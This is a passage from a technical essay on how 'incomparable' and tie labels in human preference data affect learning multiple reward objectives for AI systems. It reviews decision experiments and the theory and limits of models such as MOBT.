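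Two years earlier, three members of the team had described how to run such an experiment in *Analyse expérimentale du comportement décisionnel* (Deparis, Mousseau and Oztürk, 2010). In their design, students at an engineering school near Paris who are really looking for somewhere to live during their final internship compare apartments by rent and by distance from places that matter to them. In a first series of choices, they pick one of two apartments or say that both are equally good. The pairs seem unrelated, but they belong to sequences that close in on apartments the student finds equally good. This gives three curves for each student, and all the apartments on one curve have the same overall value. In a second series, which varies the conflict within a pair and the distance between the curves, only half the students may answer "incomparable".

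The researchers can use the curves to change the size of the conflict without making either option better. With equal weights, for example, answers scoring (6, 5) and (5, 6) on helpfulness and safety lie on the same curve as A and C, since all four total 11. The first two differ by (1, −1), while A and C differ by (5, −5).

In the 2012 results, a large attribute spread led participants to answer "incomparable" more often if they had that option, and "equally good" more often if they could only state a preference or indifference. The size of the conflict therefore affected their answers. Tversky and Shafir's experiments had instead compared conflict with no conflict, a comparison that later replicated poorly.

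The spread explains this result better than Shubatt and Yang's value-dissimilarity ratio does. Two options on the same curve have no difference in overall value, so their ratio is 0 however far apart they are, and it can't explain why people hesitate more over distant pairs. MOBT can, because its score for "incomparable" rises with the spread. The ratio could still explain the result if the estimated curve misses the student's true curve by a small fixed amount. The pair would then have a small difference in value, and dividing it by larger trade-offs would give a smaller ratio.

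MOBT does not predict the other half of the result, that participants without the "incomparable" label said "equally good" more often as the conflict grew. Removing a label from a softmax leaves the relative odds of the remaining labels unchanged. Without "incomparable", and with α = 0.5 as before, MOBT gives "equally good" a probability of 0.45 for A and C, the same as for two identical answers. These participants seem to have mostly said "equally good" where they would have said "incomparable", instead of dividing those answers among the remaining labels in proportion. If labellers do the same, a data set that codes ties as 0.5 mixes true ties with pairs that the labeller could not rank.

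A related effect appears when people have to name an exact trade-off. In a matching task, people see a full description of one apartment and a description of a second without its rent, and they fill in the rent that would make the two equally good. In the reversed task, they see the second apartment with that rent and fill in the rent for the first. A consistent person would give the first apartment's original rent. *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* reports that people's answers differ from the original rent in a systematic direction, and by more when the trade-off is larger.

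A judge with a range of weights would also show a gap that grows with the size of the trade-off. For the range [0.4, 0.6], the interval of safety scores that can offset one point of helpfulness is 0.83 points wide, and the interval for five points is 4.17 points wide. However, a person with a single exchange rate would also show growing gaps if their errors were proportional to the trade-off.

### Flipping a coin over a kidney

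The experiment closest to AI training is in *Indecision Modeling* (2020). McElfresh, Chan and colleagues wanted to know what indecision means because researchers use people's stated preferences to guide AI systems. Each participant answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. The questions described the patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group could answer that a coin flip should decide, and the other had to choose a patient.

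| Group | Votes for the majority's patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | none |

If people flip a coin only when the patients are about equally deserving, each coin flip should count as half a vote for each patient. The less popular patient would then have 23% of the votes in the first group, but received only 17% in the group that had to choose. Discarding the coin flips instead leaves that patient with 11%, which is too low. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both interpretations at the 1% level, although their chi-squared test on votes treats each person's 15 answers as independent.

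If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the less popular patient about 29% of the time when they had to pick one, so they leaned the same way as everyone else but less strongly. McElfresh and colleagues propose a model in which an undecided person who must answer either thinks again until a preference emerges or picks at random. For the model to fit these pooled figures, a little over half of the undecided people would have to think again.

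A developer who forces a choice therefore records a real but weakened leaning, and one who discards the undecided cases makes opinion look more united than it is. The experiment doesn't show that conflict caused the indecision. McElfresh and colleagues list several other causes, such as finding both options too poor, finding both attractive, or not wanting to "play god".

They also give a model of indecision from conflict that differs from MOBT. The score for preferring an option is its smallest lead on any feature, which is negative if the option trails on any of them, and the score for indecision is a constant λ. For A and C, both preferences score −5. For B and C they score −1 and −3, and for B and D they score 1 and −4. With λ = 0, the probabilities of indecision for these three pairs are 0.99, 0.71 and 0.27. A large advantage never counts as conflict under this model, as it can with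 the spread, but a large advantage on one objective also doesn't raise the preference score if the answer ties on another. An answer that leads by 4 points on one objective and ties on four others gets a preference score of 0, and so does one that leads by 40, so indecision stays about as likely as a preference for the better answer.

### Free and forced choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they showed participants all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths. For example, some had a famous brand and basic features, while the only wireless one had a lesser-known brand.

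One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each participant and asked for a final choice, and one participant in four received the headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 in the first and £6 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could try the headsets before the final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more. Participants in the second learned nothing new, so deferring only gave them more time to decide.

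People who were free to defer generally made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. Among those who did defer, most made choices that fitted a model of incomplete preferences better than a model of a complete ranking. In the incomplete-preferences model, a person chooses when one option is at least as good as all the others and otherwise defers. People who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, and among those who had to choose, indecisive people were more often inconsistent.

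But people with complete preferences could also show this gain in consistency. Someone who has a complete ranking but perceives it through noise will make most of their mistakes on close calls. If they skip those, their remaining choices will look more consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. They also found some evidence that the group without the option to defer caught up in consistency during the experiment, which suggests that some people were still working out what they wanted.

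### Telling indifference from indecision

Someone who picks only one option from each menu can't show that two are equally good. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, therefore let participants select as many options as they liked. The experiment had 273 participants and 50 menus built from £10 gift cards. Some participants had to select at least one option from every menu, while others could avoid or delay a choice at a small cost.

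Gerasimou compared each person's selections with three models. In the first, the person has a complete ranking and selects everything tied for best. In the second, the deferral model from the headset experiments, a person who selects both of two options considers them equally good, and a person who defers can't rank them. In the third, the person selects every option that no other option beats.

When there are only two options, the third model predicts that people select both, whether they are indifferent between them or find them incomparable. Adding a third option can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the judge from the small-improvement argument, who can rank neither A nor a slightly safer version of A against C, sees all three answers. The judge selects the safer version and C, but would select only the safer version if A and C were equally good. An experimenter can therefore observe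 the effect of a small improvement without asking anyone what "incomparable" means.

Gerasimou counted a model as a good fit if a person's selections were within 10% of what it predicts. By that standard, at least one of the three models fitted 56% of participants. A complete ranking was best for 34% of all participants, and a model with incomplete preferences was best for 22%. In nearly two thirds of that 22%, or about one participant in seven, the recovered preferences contained both ties and separate gaps. These people treated "equally good" and "can't rank" as different relations over many menus, a pattern that random error would seldom produce. The other 44% of participants fitted none of the models well. The experiment also didn't measure how much objectives conflicted in the choice between gift cards for different shops, so it doesn't show whether gaps are more common when conflict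 is greater.

### Hard comparisons that have a right answer

The main rival explanation is that conflict makes comparison noisy. On this view a complete ranking exists, but people have to add up advantages and disadvantages to find it, and they do this less reliably when more of them cancel out. People would then label two options "incomparable" because they can't work out how they rank.

Shubatt and Yang tested how well their ratio predicts such noise. In the October 2026 version, participants in one experiment chose between phone plans with two to four kinds of fee for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. The better plan was the cheaper one. Half the participants could win a bonus that depended on the money they saved, and the better plan was worth $4.78 more on average. A second experiment offered payments at different dates. Together, the two experiments covered 1,759 problems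 and more than 66,000 decisions. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang used existing data with nearly 10,000 problems and over a million decisions.

In the phone-plan experiment, people who saw the same problem twice changed their answer about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. For lotteries, the figure rose from 16% to nearly 30%. As the ratio fell, people in all three domains also made more errors, took longer to respond and reported a higher chance of having chosen wrongly. For phone plans and lotteries, these relationships stayed the same when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in value, so they did not come only from pairs with nearly equal totals.

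The model accounts for 70% of the predictable variation in choices between phone plans and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments. Adding its noise to leading models of lottery and intertemporal choice improved their predictions by 10–22%.

Even on the hardest problems, people were far more consistent than if they had picked at random, which would have made them change their answer half the time. If everyone is alike and the two answers are independent, a 20% rate of changed answers implies that people picked their more usual option about 89% of the time, and a 30% rate implies about 82%. The lottery data probably understate the noise, because the repeated problems directly followed one another and people could remember their previous answer.

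The phone plans are the clearest evidence for the rival explanation. One plan in every pair cost the customer less, so every pair could be ranked, yet conflict still made people slower, less consistent and less sure. Hesitation over a conflicting pair therefore doesn't prove that the options are incomparable. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) simplify the task further by asking people which of two sequences of numbers has the larger sum, where only the arithmetic can be hard.

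The evidence from lotteries and delayed payments is less informative about whether preferences are complete. Nobody knows the right answer in these choices, so Shubatt and Yang estimate people's preferences from what they choose and count departures from those estimates as errors. This method assumes from the start that each person has a complete ranking. Someone who had a range of acceptable trade-offs and chose somewhat arbitrarily within it would also look error-prone.

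Disagreement between people can also look like noise when researchers pool their choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tries to separate the two by working out which patterns of choice among three options could result from difficulty alone if everyone had the same preferences. Shubatt and Yang's main measure avoids the problem by comparing each person's answer with their own earlier answer.

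### Do reversals count against a complete ranking?

Random changes of mind are easy to reconcile with a complete ranking, but predictable ones seem harder. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, base their argument against completeness on predictable reversals. In one study they describe, people compared a programme that would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year with one that would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing value that would make the programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers implying that they preferred the complete clean-up.

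Shubatt and Yang show that some preference reversals are compatible with a complete ranking. Most people prefer a 94% chance of $4.75 to a 19% chance of $23.50, yet they put a higher price on the second lottery. In their model, someone who can't easily compare a lottery with money gives a price closer to the middle of the plausible range. That middle is close to $12 for the second lottery, well above its average payout of about $4.50, and about $2.40 for the first. The first lottery is also easier to price, so its price moves less towards the middle.

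If this is right, measuring value differently should remove the reversal. Shubatt and Yang asked people what chance of winning a fixed prize would be as good as each lottery. Such a chance is easier to compare with the long shot, and the reversal disappeared in the aggregate. They also created reversals with delayed payments, then removed them by having people state delays instead of amounts.

This weakens the argument from reversals but doesn't refute it. Cailloux and Destercke also cite Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in which people's preferences between two responses to an epidemic changed depending on whether the outcomes were worded as lives saved or as deaths. The trade-off is the same under both wordings, so its difficulty alone can't explain the change.

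Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Cailloux and Destercke say that a person prefers one option to another only if the attraction stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in context. Under that definition, an unstable answer is a gap in the person's preferences. Shubatt and Yang would call many of the same answers errors about a preference the person does have. The difference matters to a developer because enough labels will average out errors but not gaps.

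### Intervals instead of a single number

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) look for behaviour that no plausible complete preference could produce, instead of asking whether two options are incomparable. Participants bet on which of two shapes is larger, and the researchers make the task harder by giving the shapes more sides of different lengths.

For each bet, participants say what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet, giving either a single percentage or an interval. The payment rule resembles Karni and Vierø's. A computer draws a lottery at random, and participants get either the lottery or the bet, depending on their interval. If the draw falls inside the interval, they get one or the other with equal probability, rather than choosing later. In a separate question, they choose between the two bets or choose a probability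 for each.

Suppose someone answers "45% to 55%" for both bets, and the computer draws a lottery with a 54% chance of winning. Because 54% is within both ranges, the person has asked for an even mixture of the lottery and the bet on the left shape instead of the lottery alone, and likewise for the right shape. If their preferences are complete, they must consider each mixture at least as good as the lottery. If they also like hedging, or at least don't mind it, they must consider an even blend of the two mixtures at least as good as the lottery too. Half of that blend is the lottery, and the other half is the two bets in equal parts. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the blend wins with probability ½ × 50% + ½ × 54% = 52%, whichever shape is larger. But anyone who wants the prize would prefer a 54% chance of winning it to a 52% chance.

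Many answers were consistent with ordinary expected utility. The rest almost always contradicted the usual models of caution under uncertainty too, and often contradicted a very general class of complete preferences. Participants tended to take longer in rounds where they gave an interval, which suggests they were not just careless.

Noise explains this less easily than it explains a deferral or a change of mind. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person ends up with a best guess about which option is better, and Halevy and colleagues point out that models of costly learning also predict a strict preference once someone stops gathering information. Such a person would name a single percentage, though it might be different the next day.

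However, the gap concerns facts, not values. One shape is larger, a ruler would show which, and everybody wants the money. The participants are like the labeller who doesn't know the right dose of a fever drug. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment comes closer to a conflict of tastes but doesn't vary the size of the conflict. The apartment experiment does vary it, but relies on people's own use of the word "incomparable". None of these experiments both measures a conflict between values and rules out a complete ranking hidden by noise.

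### From apartments and lotteries to AI answers

People who label AI answers have a different task from most of these participants. An apartment's rent and distance are given, so the conflict is easy to see. A labeller has to read two long answers and judge how helpful and how safe each one is before comparing them, which adds errors that are absent from the experiments. Labellers are also unaffected by the result, while the students needed somewhere to live. The effect of attribute spread may therefore be weaker or stronger for labels, and we can't infer the value of γ in MOBT from the size of the effect among apartments.

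The phone plan task resembles labelling because participants judged on behalf of someone else by a standard that others had set. If a company's guidelines fix how much safety counts against helpfulness, each pair also has a right answer by that standard. "Can't decide" then mostly reflects effort and error, and more time or more labellers should help. If the guidelines leave the trade-off open, as the kidney questions did, more labellers may only show how people lean when forced to answer.

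A developer could try to test which case applies by improving one answer slightly. With one more point of safety, A has a total of 12 against C's 11. The improved A should win more than half of the forced choices if equal weights are right and people merely struggle to apply them, but there is no reason to expect this if the trade-off is open. However, δ is now (5, −4), so the ratio is only 1/9. Based on the curve from Shubatt and Yang's simulations, people would pick the improved A about 53% of the time. A developer would need about 2,400 labels on this one pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the 5% significance level.

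## What can be learned about the objectives from "incomparable" labels?

Many "incomparable" labels together narrow down what the objectives can be, though a single such label on A and C doesn't show which answer is more helpful, or even that helpfulness is one of the standards. If the labeller never errs, the labels imply a minimum number of objectives. If the labeller errs as a model such as MOBT describes, the labels also give some information about how large the differences between answers are.

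### The fewest objectives behind an order

Suppose a judge always prefers a dominant option and answers "incomparable" whenever the objectives conflict. The judgements then form a partial order, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. Among the fever answers, B and C rank above D, and every other pair is unordered.

In their 2025 paper, Drago and colleagues work out the smallest number of objectives that could produce such an order. Each objective ranks all the options from best to worst, and the order places X above Y exactly when every objective ranks X higher. Mathematicians call this smallest number the order dimension.

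The fever answers have order dimension 2, because a single ranking would make every pair comparable, while the rankings by helpfulness (A, B, C, D) and safety (C, B, D, A) together leave exactly the right pairs incomparable. But the rankings A, C, B, D and B, C, D, A fit all six judgements equally well, and they reverse the order of B and C on both objectives. Even perfect labels therefore don't determine whether B is more helpful than C.

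Some sets of labels can only be explained by three or more objectives. Suppose three good answers, G1 to G3, score (1, 3, 3), (3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1) on helpfulness, safety and clarity, and three poor ones, P1 to P3, score (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Each good answer dominates two of the poor ones and conflicts with the one that shares its number. For G1 and P1 to conflict, at least one objective must rank P1 above G1. The same objective can't also rank P2 above G2, because it would then have to rank P1 above G1, G1 above P2, P2 above G2 and G2 above P1, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so a consistent judge who gives these labels must be using at least three objectives. The judge may be using more, because adding an objective that ranks the options exactly as another does wouldn't change the labels.

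Finding the order dimension is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Even checking whether three rankings are enough is NP-hard.

Drago and colleagues therefore suggest accepting more objectives than necessary. Their method uses the width of the order, which is the size of the largest group of options that are all incomparable with each other. The width is quick to compute and never smaller than the dimension. The method splits the options into that many chains, which are groups whose members are all comparable with each other. For each chain, it builds a ranking that puts the chain's members above every option they are incomparable with. The fever answers have width 3 because A, B and C are all incomparable, so the method produces three rankings, although two would be enough. It also produces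 an unnecessary third ranking in the paper's example with seven trajectories, where the first two rankings reproduce the whole order.

An order also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters once outcomes are uncertain. Drago and colleagues give an example with three ranked trajectories, whose utilities could be (4, 2, 0) or (4, 2, −2). One policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, leads to the best or the middle trajectory with equal chances and has an expected utility of 3 in both cases. Another leads to the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 3.2 with the first utilities and 2.8 with the second. The ranking fits both sets of utilities, so it can't show which policy is better. A ranking can show this only when one policy has at least as high a chance as the other of ending among the best n trajectories,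 for every n. For partial orders, the paper's test requires checking every full ranking that fits the order, and there can be a vast number of them.

A noisy judge can be more informative than a perfect one. In Bradley–Terry and MOBT, how often a judge gives each label depends on the size of the differences, so label frequencies provide information about distances that an order alone does not. In the 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues study what a program can learn from these frequencies. They assume that the program knows the number of objectives, d, because a developer has to tell the labellers which criteria to consider anyway.

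### Why the loss has more than one valley

The program receives k features of each option and treats every objective as an unknown weighted sum of them. It searches for the weights and parameters that minimize the loss, which is the negative log probability the model assigns to the recorded labels. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in this setting, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A program that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get stuck above the lowest point.

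Models that meet the four requirements for extreme cases lose this advantage. Drago and colleagues prove by contradiction that these models' loss can't be convex for every label. They suppose that it is, then look along a line of conflicting differences, such as (x, −x) for two objectives. At both ends of the line the most probable label must be "incomparable", and at x = 0 it must be "equally good".

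1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the most probable of four labels, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability p all along the line.
2. At x = 0, "equally good" is more probable than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.
3. If "equally good" kept a positive probability at one end, its loss would level off there. A convex curve that levels off towards one end never rises in that direction, so the label would be at least as probable at that end as at x = 0. It would then beat "incomparable" at the end too, which the requirements forbid. Its probability must therefore fall to zero at both ends.
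4. The two preferences share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Neither can reach p, so each keeps more than 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses level off at both ends as well, so they too are constant.
5. If three probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equally good" then has probability zero everywhere, including at x = 0, where it should be the most probable label.

In MOBT with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the loss for an "incomparable" label is 1.54 at x = 0 and 0.10 at both x = 5 and x = −5. The two low-loss regions correspond to two explanations of the label. Either the first objective favours A and the second favours C, or the reverse. A program that picks the wrong region for every pair has only swapped the objectives' names. Problems arise when it picks the wrong region for only some pairs and can't reduce the loss further from there.

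With two objectives, a program can avoid the trap by trying each possible choice of valley for every pair, because the loss is convex once those choices are fixed. For 100 "incomparable" labels there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but most contain choices that contradict each other. If the options have three features, Drago and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 4,951 combinations to try. This maximum grows quickly with the number of features, reaching about 10⁴⁸ for 25 features and 1,000 such labels. With three objectives, the program must choose among all the directions in a plane for each pair, instead of between two valleys, and whether any efficient method finds the lowest point is an open question.

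### How the error depends on the number of labels

Drago and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much worse the learned model predicts the judge's labels than the true model does, in average log-probability. Suppose the program has N labelled pairs and finds the lowest point of the loss. With probability at least 1 − q, the divergence is then at most of the order of

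RΛ · d^(3/2) · k · √(log(1/q) / N),

where R limits the size of the parameters and Λ the difference in features within a pair. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many labels halve the bound. If real labels don't follow MOBT, the bound still holds after adding the smallest error that any version of MOBT would make.

If the program stops at a point that is only locally best, a second term appears (and γ also multiplies the first):

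γRΛ · √(dk) · P(∥).

Here P(∥) is Drago and colleagues' index of conflict, the overall probability of an "incomparable" label. N does not appear in the term, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The actual error may be smaller, since both terms are upper limits, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

For two or three objectives, the average spread limits the index:

P(∥) ≤ P₀ + ¼ · γ · √d · (average spread),

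where P₀ is the probability that the judge calls two identical options incomparable. (The paper has a constant that can be smaller than ¼.) With the parameters above, P₀ is 0.22 and the average spread of the fever answers is 2.75, so the index is at most 0.70. Averaging MOBT's probabilities over the six pairs gives 0.53.

A developer could reduce the persistent error term by showing fewer pairs with a large spread. But those pairs provide most of the information about how the objectives differ, so the program would learn less about the objectives even though it predicted labels better.

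### What unlimited labels would determine

Because MOBT uses only the sum and the spread of δ, two sets of objectives that give the same sum and spread for every pair produce the same labels. Drago and colleagues describe all such sets, if the pairs shown are varied enough. With k features, this takes at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, or 325 for 25 features.

The labels then determine α, β and the aggregate utility, apart from a constant that shifts every option equally. They don't determine the length of the conflict component, because halving it and doubling γ leaves every probability the same. The program therefore has to fix γ in advance. Suppose the judge's true γ is 0.35 and the developer sets it to 0.7, which is also in the permitted range for two objectives. The learned scores then contain half the conflict:

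| Answer | True scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | (7.25, 3.75) |
| B | (7, 6) | (6.75, 6.25) |
| C | (4, 7) | (4.75, 6.25) |
| D | (3, 5) | (3.5, 4.5) |

B now dominates C, although the two really conflict, and the share of conflicting pairs drops from four in six to three in six. Both sets of scores predict the same labels, so under MOBT we can't determine even the simplest measure of disagreement, a count of conflicting pairs, from the labels.

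With two objectives, the only other thing left open is which is which. With three or more, one can rotate the scores by any angle about the diagonal, the line on which all objectives are equal, or reflect them, and no label probability changes. Here are two sets of scores for three answers on three objectives:

| Answer | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| X | (6, 3, 3) | (2, 5, 5) |
| Y | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 3) |
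| Z | (2, 6, 4) | (6, 2, 4) |

The second set is the first after half a turn about the diagonal, which replaces each score by two thirds of the answer's total minus that score. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, MOBT gives the same probabilities for both:

| Pair | δ, first set | δ, second set | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | (3, 0, 0) | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
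| X and Z | (4, −3, −1) | (−4, 3, 1) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Y and Z | (1, −3, −1) | (−3, 1, −1) | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Answer X dominates answer Y in the first set of objectives and conflicts with it in the second. The first objective ranks the answers X, Y, Z in one set and Z, Y, X in the other. Millions of labels would not help to choose between the two sets.

Drago and colleagues conjecture that four labels set an intrinsic limit on how many objectives anyone can recover. That looks too pessimistic, because the rotations come from the spread, not from the number of labels. The sign-based score for "incomparable", κ(Σ|δᵢ| − |Σδᵢ|) + β, uses the same four labels and meets the same requirements if κ is large enough. As the pairs vary, this score bends wherever an objective switches from favouring one option to favouring the other, because |δᵢ| has a kink at zero. It also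 bends where the sum changes sign. Since the labels determine the sum, the sharpness of that bend gives κ. Each of the other bends then gives one objective up to its sign, and the signs follow because the objectives must add up to the known sum.

With unlimited labels and pairs that vary in every direction, this recovers any number of objectives, though not their names, as long as none is a weighted combination of the others. Finding the bends in a limited number of noisy labels could be much harder, and nobody has tried it.

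### What this means for the policies

A developer who has learned several objectives can choose a weight for each and train a policy to maximise the weighted sum. If the weights are equal, the result is the same as with the true objectives, however many there are, because the labels determine the equally weighted sum.

When the weights are unequal, one can still hope for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy dominates. Drago and colleagues show that weighting the learned objectives amounts to weighting the true ones differently. The rotation changes the direction in which the weights depart from equality, and the size of the departure is multiplied by c, the true γ divided by the value the developer chose. They assume the developer didn't choose too low a value, so c is at most 1. The policy is Pareto optimal if all the resulting true weights are positive.

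With two objectives, this works for nearly all weights, but some trade-offs may be unreachable. In the example with half the conflict (c = 0.5), trying every weight on the learned scores covers only true weights on helpfulness from 0.25 to 0.75. C is the best answer when helpfulness has less than a quarter of the weight, but no weighting of the learned scores puts it strictly first. If the developer happens to choose the true γ, no trade-offs are lost.

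With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and those that are safe under any rotation fill its inscribed circle, about 60% of the area. Even with safe weights, the developer may not get the intended trade-off. Under the half turn, a developer who gives the first learned objective half of the weight and the others a quarter each is giving the first true objective a sixth.

Outside the circle, the policy can be worse than another on every objective. Suppose one answer beats another by 2.4, 2.4 and 10 points. After the half turn, the differences are about 7.5, 7.5 and −0.1, so a developer who puts all the weight on the third learned objective picks the worse answer. Drago and colleagues prove that no other policy can be better on all three objectives by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. That range is 10 points here, so the limit is 2.5, and the smallest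 difference in the example, 2.4, is close to it. Choosing a γ at least twice the true value removes the danger but covers fewer trade-offs.

For more than three objectives, the theorem covers only nearly equal weights. These weights make up about 30% of the possible weights for four objectives and 13% for five.

These results assume that the program has found the true label probabilities. With a finite number of labels, N, and two or three objectives, one part of the bound on the distance from Pareto optimality shrinks only with the fourth root of N, so halving that part takes 16 times as many labels. The bound also still includes the term from the index of conflict. Drago and colleagues say they did not try to make this bound as tight as possible.

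### A test on a grid

The paper's only experiment uses a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and takes 20 steps, at each step moving to a neighbouring cell or staying put. One objective rewards time in the bottom right corner, and another rewards being close to the top row. The third penalises cells next to two obstacles, and the version with two objectives leaves it out. The features are the number of visits to each of the 25 cells.

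In each of ten runs, Drago and colleagues collected 2,000 trajectories, drew 5,000 pairs and had a program label them using MOBT's probabilities. They set γ to the judge's true value, 0.5. They fitted the model to 3,200 of the labels, after setting aside others for testing and for deciding when to stop training.

With two objectives, the learned map for the corner was almost exactly right, and the map for the top row was correct apart from a constant shift. With three objectives, part of the penalty for the obstacles leaked into the other two maps, and the map for the top row also included a reward for the bottom right corner. A rotation would produce this kind of mixing. Too few labels or an unlucky stopping point could also cause it, but a rotation is more likely because the result for two objectives was clean under the same settings.

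The experiment also shows that the error bounds are too loose to predict the size of the error, though they are useful for showing what it depends on. Two trajectories can differ by up to 28 in their features, so with two objectives and R = 1, the term for locally best solutions is about 100 times the index of conflict, before any hidden constant. A model that ignores the data and gives every label a probability of 1/4 has a divergence of at most 1.39, so the index would have to be below about 1.4% for the bound to guarantee a lower divergence.

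No human took part, and the judge followed the same formula that the program was fitting. Drago and colleagues leave judges who deviate from the model to future work, and they didn't train policies on the learned maps. The greater risk with people is that they answer "can't decide" for reasons other than conflict, such as not knowing the right dose of a drug. MOBT would still attribute those answers to conflict and learn objectives that differ most on the questions people find hardest.

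### Asking the judge for more

Other methods get around the ambiguity by changing the question.

| Judge's task | Answers needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of four labels (MOBT) | One per pair | Scale of the conflict, and the objectives' names or a rotation |
| Choose under weights shown with the pair | One per pair and set of weights | Little, if the weights vary enough |
| Choose on each objective separately | d per pair | How to trade the objectives off |
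| Choose overall by an unstated weighting | One per pair | Everything but the weighted sum |
| Select any number of options from a set | One per set | Which option beats which, and ties versus gaps |

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) show the judge a set of weights along with the two trajectories and ask which is better under those weights. Drago and colleagues point out that this supplies the information that plain comparisons lack and allows the program to recover every policy that is best for some weights. They object that it demands a lot of the judge. To compare A and C with 60% of the weight on helpfulness, a person has to know, in numbers, how much more helpful A is and how much safer C is.

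Judging one objective at a time is easier. LEMUR, a 2026 method by Adikari and colleagues, has a separate teacher for each objective, and some developers of language models collect separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each judgement is then tied to a known objective, so no "incomparable" label is needed. But nobody weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. Under Bradley–Terry, the scale of each learned objective reflects how consistently people judge it, not how much it matters, so the developer has to get the relative weights from another source. The four-label method does provide them, because its preference labels determine the aggregate utility.

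Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume a judge who privately weighs the objectives and reports only which option is better, with Bradley–Terry noise. They report that the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to d/ε², and that no method can improve on this rate. Their stated aim is to infer the objectives themselves, but the proof sketch treats the differences in the objectives' scores as known, so it estimates only the weights. If the objectives are also unknown, labels from one fixed weighting determine only the weighted sum, which is a single reward.

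Benavoli and colleagues replace pairs with larger sets, from which people select every option they would not rule out. A judge who selects A, B and C from the four fever answers marks three pairs as incomparable at once. But the selection doesn't show which of the three beats D, and it doesn't distinguish incomparable answers from equally good ones, since a judge would select both answers in either case.

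These methods could be combined. For three objectives, the four labels leave only the scale, one angle and whether to reflect undetermined. A modest number of extra questions about single objectives might settle the angle and the reflection, so most of the data could still be four-way labels, which are easier to collect. The saving shrinks as objectives are added, because the number of unknown angles is (d − 1)(d − 2)/2, which is 6 for five objectives and 36 for ten.

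## What does a single reward lose when objectives conflict?

A developer can fit one reward to avoid the extra labels or questions needed to separate the objectives. If that reward is the equally weighted sum, the difference in reward between two answers is d times the mean of δ, and the conflict component has no effect on it. The fever answers A, B, C and D have totals of 11, 13, 11 and 8. A and C have the largest spread of any pair, but they receive the same reward.

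A single reward can also make a model strongly favour one answer in such a pair because of a very small difference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual training objective, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose A and C start out equally likely and A's safety then rises from 2 to 2.1. The odds of A against C become about 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.1, and 22,000 to 1 if β is 0.01. A judge whose weight on helpfulness could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 would still find the two incomparable, as in the small-improvement argument.

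### Discarding, tying or forcing the hard pairs

Suppose a judge ranks B and C above D but can't rank the other four pairs. The developer can discard those pairs, record them as ties or make the judge choose.

Discarding leaves two labels, B over D and C over D. Any reward that gives both objectives positive weight fits these labels, so they don't show how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. The fitted reward still has an exchange rate between the two, which comes from the fitting procedure. If the reward is linear in the two scores and the developer adds a tiny penalty on large weights, the fit gives safety twice the weight of helpfulness. Among weights of a given length, this choice maximizes C's lead over D, the narrower of the two leads. The fitted reward then ranks B first.

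Now suppose D, the worst answer, scores 1 for helpfulness and 6 for safety instead of 3 and 5. The judge's labels stay the same, but the fit now gives helpfulness three times the weight of safety. The change to D therefore moves A, the answer with exact doses and no warnings, into first place, ahead of B by 29 to 27.

Recording the four pairs as ties gives the model contradictory labels. If each answer can have any reward, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts the rewards of B and C 0.57 above A's, and D's 1.25 below A's. The model then predicts that people prefer C to A 64% of the time and A to D 78% of the time, although both pairs were recorded as ties.

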